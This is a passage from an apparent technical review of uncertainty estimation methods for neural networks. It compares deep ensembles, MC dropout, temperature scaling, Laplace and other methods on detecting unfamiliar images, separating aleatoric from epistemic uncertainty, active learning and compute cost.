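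| Method | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain softmax | 0.777 | 0.779 | 0.872 | 0.912 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.788 | 0.803 | 0.874 | 0.919 |
| MC dropout | 0.773 | 0.780 | 0.838 | 0.894 |
| Variational | 0.748 | 0.778 | 0.828 | 0.835 |
| Laplace | 0.785 | 0.821 | 0.868 | 0.901 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.783 | 0.820 | 0.901 | 0.928 |
| DDU | 0.681 | 0.798 | 0.899 | 0.935 |
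| Credal wrapper | 0.800 | 0.828 | 0.918 | 0.952 |

The deep ensemble outperformed plain softmax in every column. MC dropout and variational inference did not clearly outperform plain softmax in any column, and both were clearly worse on CIFAR-10. The Laplace approximation did well on far images for ImageNet but did slightly worse than plain softmax on CIFAR-10. Knowing that a method is called Bayesian is therefore little help in predicting how well it will detect unfamiliar images.

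Comparing the ensemble only with plain softmax would exaggerate its benefit on ImageNet. Temperature scaling achieved more than half of the ensemble's gain on far images and scored slightly higher than the ensemble on near images. The ImageNet ensemble may also have been weaker than usual, because all ten networks started from the same pretrained weights and differed only through randomness in further training. The CIFAR-10 networks started from different random weights, and their ensemble clearly outperformed temperature scaling.

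The choice of uncertainty measure affects the results. The credal wrapper takes the lowest and highest probability that the ten networks give each class, and measures epistemic uncertainty as the difference between the highest and lowest entropy possible within those limits. Using this measure instead of the deep ensemble's mutual information raised the AUROC on far CIFAR-10 images from 0.928 to 0.952 without further training, a larger gain than the ensemble had over plain softmax. In selective prediction on ImageNet, however, the wrapper scored 0.930, below the ensemble's 0.935.

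Detecting unfamiliar images depends on how much more uncertain a network is about them than about familiar images. When Ovadia and colleagues gave their CIFAR-10 networks pictures of house numbers, temperature scaling produced the highest entropy of all the methods. But a temperature above 1 also raises the entropy of familiar images, so high entropy on the house numbers is not enough for detection.

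In another test, they trained convolutional networks to assign DNA sequences to ten classes of bacteria, then tested them with sequences from 60 unknown classes mixed in. The deep ensemble did best, ahead of MC dropout and temperature scaling, but it was right on fewer than 65% of the sequences to which it gave a confidence of at least 0.9.

A network may also be uncertain about many familiar medical images, which makes it harder to use uncertainty to detect unfamiliar ones. Leibig and colleagues gave their retinal networks ordinary ImageNet photographs. MC dropout's uncertainty was higher for these photographs on average, but the values overlapped with those for the Kaggle retinal images. Many retinal images lie near the boundary between healthy and diseased, so they also produce high uncertainty. The researchers then trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and tries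 to reconstruct it, on the features of the training images. It reconstructed the features of the ImageNet photographs noticeably worse, so its error could be used to detect them. This agrees with the earlier evidence that detecting images from a different source is a separate task from measuring uncertainty about the label.

### Can the two kinds of uncertainty be separated?

Bayesian methods can also estimate aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty separately. If the separation works, the epistemic estimate should be better at detecting unfamiliar images, and the aleatoric estimate better at predicting where human experts disagree.

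Christensen, Dahl and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Quantification and Entanglement in Image Segmentation*, tested this on segmentation, in which a network labels every pixel. They used lung scans, throat tumour scans and retina photographs, each outlined by four or five experts. They combined four ways to model ambiguity in the images with five ways to handle uncertainty about the weights. The ambiguity methods were an ordinary softmax output and three kinds of network that generate several plausible outlines. The options for the weights were a deep ensemble of five, MC dropout, two versions of a method that fits a Gaussian to weights from late in training, and no treatment.

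The study had 19 usable combinations. It excluded a single softmax network with no Bayesian treatment of its weights, because such a network makes only one prediction and so has no epistemic estimate. Without this baseline, the study can't show how much a Bayesian treatment improves on plain softmax. For the calibration test, the researchers converted every uncertainty measure into a confidence by fitting an S-shaped curve on validation images, so all the methods had a correction similar to temperature scaling.

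An ensemble of ordinary softmax networks did best overall. Christensen and colleagues ranked the combinations from 1 (best) to 19 on each task and averaged the ranks. The softmax ensemble averaged 4.8 on lung scans, 1.6 on tumour scans and 2.5 on retinal photographs, compared with 10.5, 4.3 and 5.4 for softmax with MC dropout. An ensemble of diffusion models, which generate outlines by gradually removing noise, did slightly better than the softmax ensemble on lung scans, averaging 3.7.

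To test the separation, Christensen and colleagues compared the measure that theory recommends for a task with one that it doesn't recommend. If their scores are $U_c$ and $U_i$, and higher scores are better, the comparison is

$$\Delta = \frac{\arctan(U_c/U_i) - \pi/4}{\pi/4}.$$

$\Delta$ is zero when both measures do equally well and positive when the recommended one does better. For example, if the AUROC for detecting unfamiliar scans is 0.8 with epistemic uncertainty and 0.6 with aleatoric uncertainty, $\Delta$ is 0.18. The recommended measure did better for most models and tasks, and ensembles usually had the most favourable values.

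The separation was still incomplete. In theory, the method for modelling ambiguity should not affect the detection of unfamiliar scans, but it did for every approach except ensembles. In the models that represented uncertainty about their weights, average epistemic uncertainty was always less than a fifth of average aleatoric uncertainty. Total uncertainty was therefore almost the same as aleatoric uncertainty, so adding the epistemic part could hardly improve calibration. Multiplying the epistemic part by a constant to increase its contribution did not help.

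The usual formula for dividing uncertainty may be part of the problem. Suppose every network in an ensemble normally gives "tumour" a probability of 0.99 at some pixel, but gives it 0.6 after the researchers add heavy noise. The networks' predictions are still identical, so mutual information is zero, and the formula counts all the new uncertainty as aleatoric. Yet the probability may have fallen because noisy scans are unlike the training data.

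Christensen and colleagues caution that $\Delta$ doesn't measure statistical dependence directly and can also reflect the difficulty of the task or the formula used to divide the uncertainty. But they list Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh's *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (2024) among earlier studies in which the two estimates also tended to be correlated, and the measure that worked best was not always the one theory recommends.

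### Better uncertainty or better predictions?

Deep ensembles did well in most of these comparisons, but many of the tests also reward a network for being right more often. For squared error, better accuracy and better uncertainty estimates cannot be fully separated. The earlier identity implies that averaging the networks' predictions lowers the error, relative to the networks' average error, by the predictive variance, which measures the disagreement that signals uncertainty. If three networks give "cat" probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3 for a photograph of a cat, their average squared error is 0.17. Their variance is 0.08, so the averaged prediction of 0.7 has a squared error of 0.09.

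Calibration can also improve through both lower confidence and higher accuracy. For example, if a network has an average confidence of 0.80 and an accuracy of 0.65 on damaged images, and an ensemble has a confidence of 0.73 and an accuracy of 0.70, the gap between confidence and accuracy falls from 0.15 to 0.03. Lower confidence accounts for 0.07 of that reduction and higher accuracy for 0.05.

Ovadia and colleagues tested whether ensembles did better only because they contain more weights. They doubled the number of filters in their ordinary and dropout networks, but this improved neither accuracy nor calibration at medium to high levels of damage. This suggests that size alone does not explain the ensemble's advantage. However, the enlarged networks still had fewer weights than the ensemble, since doubling the filters roughly quadruples the weights in most layers and the ensemble had ten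 times as many weights as one network.

Active learning provides more direct evidence that better predictions matter. In the *probly* benchmark, each method started with 1,000 labelled CIFAR-10 images and chose 1,000 more in each of nine rounds. The strongest strategy was margin sampling, which picks the images whose two most probable classes have the closest probabilities. Ensembles that chose images at random matched an ordinary network that used margin sampling. The researchers attribute the ensembles' advantage mainly to better classification. Two single-network methods came close to the ensembles, so this benefit did not require averaging several networks.

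Results on the benchmark's two tabular datasets supported epistemic uncertainty even less. No method outperformed an ordinary network with margin sampling, and most did no better than one that chose examples at random. Across the methods that provided both, total uncertainty worked better than epistemic uncertainty for choosing examples. The researchers suggest that aleatoric uncertainty is high near the boundaries between classes, where new labels are useful.

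Averaging can also improve predictions in MC dropout. In *Risk-Aware Machine Learning Classifier for Skin Lesion Diagnosis*, averaging random passes improved the diagnostic performance of three standard convolutional networks by 1.4 to 2.2%. A DenseNet improved by 6.1% on basal cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer, but not significantly on melanoma, which is usually more dangerous. An average improvement therefore does not guarantee better predictions where errors are most harmful.

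The AUROC in the test on unfamiliar images depends only on the uncertainty scores, so better classification cannot directly explain the results. The ensemble outperformed plain softmax on this test, and the credal wrapper improved on the ensemble using the same networks. These gains show that several predictions contain useful information beyond a better answer. The evidence is weaker in selective prediction, where the benchmark's score combines ranking with accuracy.

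### Training runs and forward passes

The methods also differ in the resources they need for training and for classifying each image. The table takes its sample and network counts from the *probly* benchmark and its storage requirements from Ovadia and colleagues.

| Method | Training runs | Full passes per image | Storage, in networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain softmax | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Temperature scaling | 1 | 1 | 1 |
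| MC dropout, 100 samples | 1 | 100 | 1 |
| Variational, 100 samples | 1 | 100 | 2 |
| Deep ensemble of 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

On ImageNet, the benchmark's single networks took about 3 hours to train on one processor, and its ensembles took about 25 hours. On CIFAR-10, single networks took about 30 minutes and ensembles about 5 hours. Once trained, however, an ensemble of ten needs only a tenth as many forward passes as MC dropout with 100 samples.

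Both methods can take less computation than the table shows. In Ovadia and colleagues' tests, most of the benefit of an ensemble came from the first five networks, and dropout and variational inference also showed diminishing returns beyond five samples. MC dropout with five passes would take half as long per image as an ensemble of ten and need only one training run. Christensen and colleagues suggest MC dropout when training an ensemble would take too much computation, because it did slightly better overall than the other single-run methods in their study.

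Whether the time taken by the extra passes matters depends on the use. Leibig and colleagues' retinal network took about 200 milliseconds per image to compute its uncertainty, which is negligible when a patient is waiting for a diagnosis. A car camera recording 30 images a second leaves only about 33 milliseconds to process each one.

The benchmark also included ensembles that need less compute because their members share weights. One version trained ten separate last layers on a single shared network. Its selective prediction score on ImageNet was 0.902, below plain softmax at 0.927, and its AUROC for far images on CIFAR-10 was 0.498, no better than guessing. BatchEnsemble scored 0.912 on ImageNet and matched plain softmax on CIFAR-10.

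Gillis and Trappenberg rate some single-pass methods, including DDU, among the best for detecting unfamiliar inputs, even though they need little computation. The benchmark results support this for CIFAR-10, where DDU scored slightly higher than the deep ensemble on far images and almost as high on near ones. On ImageNet, however, DDU's AUROC for near images was 0.681, well below the 0.777 for plain softmax, which also uses a single pass.
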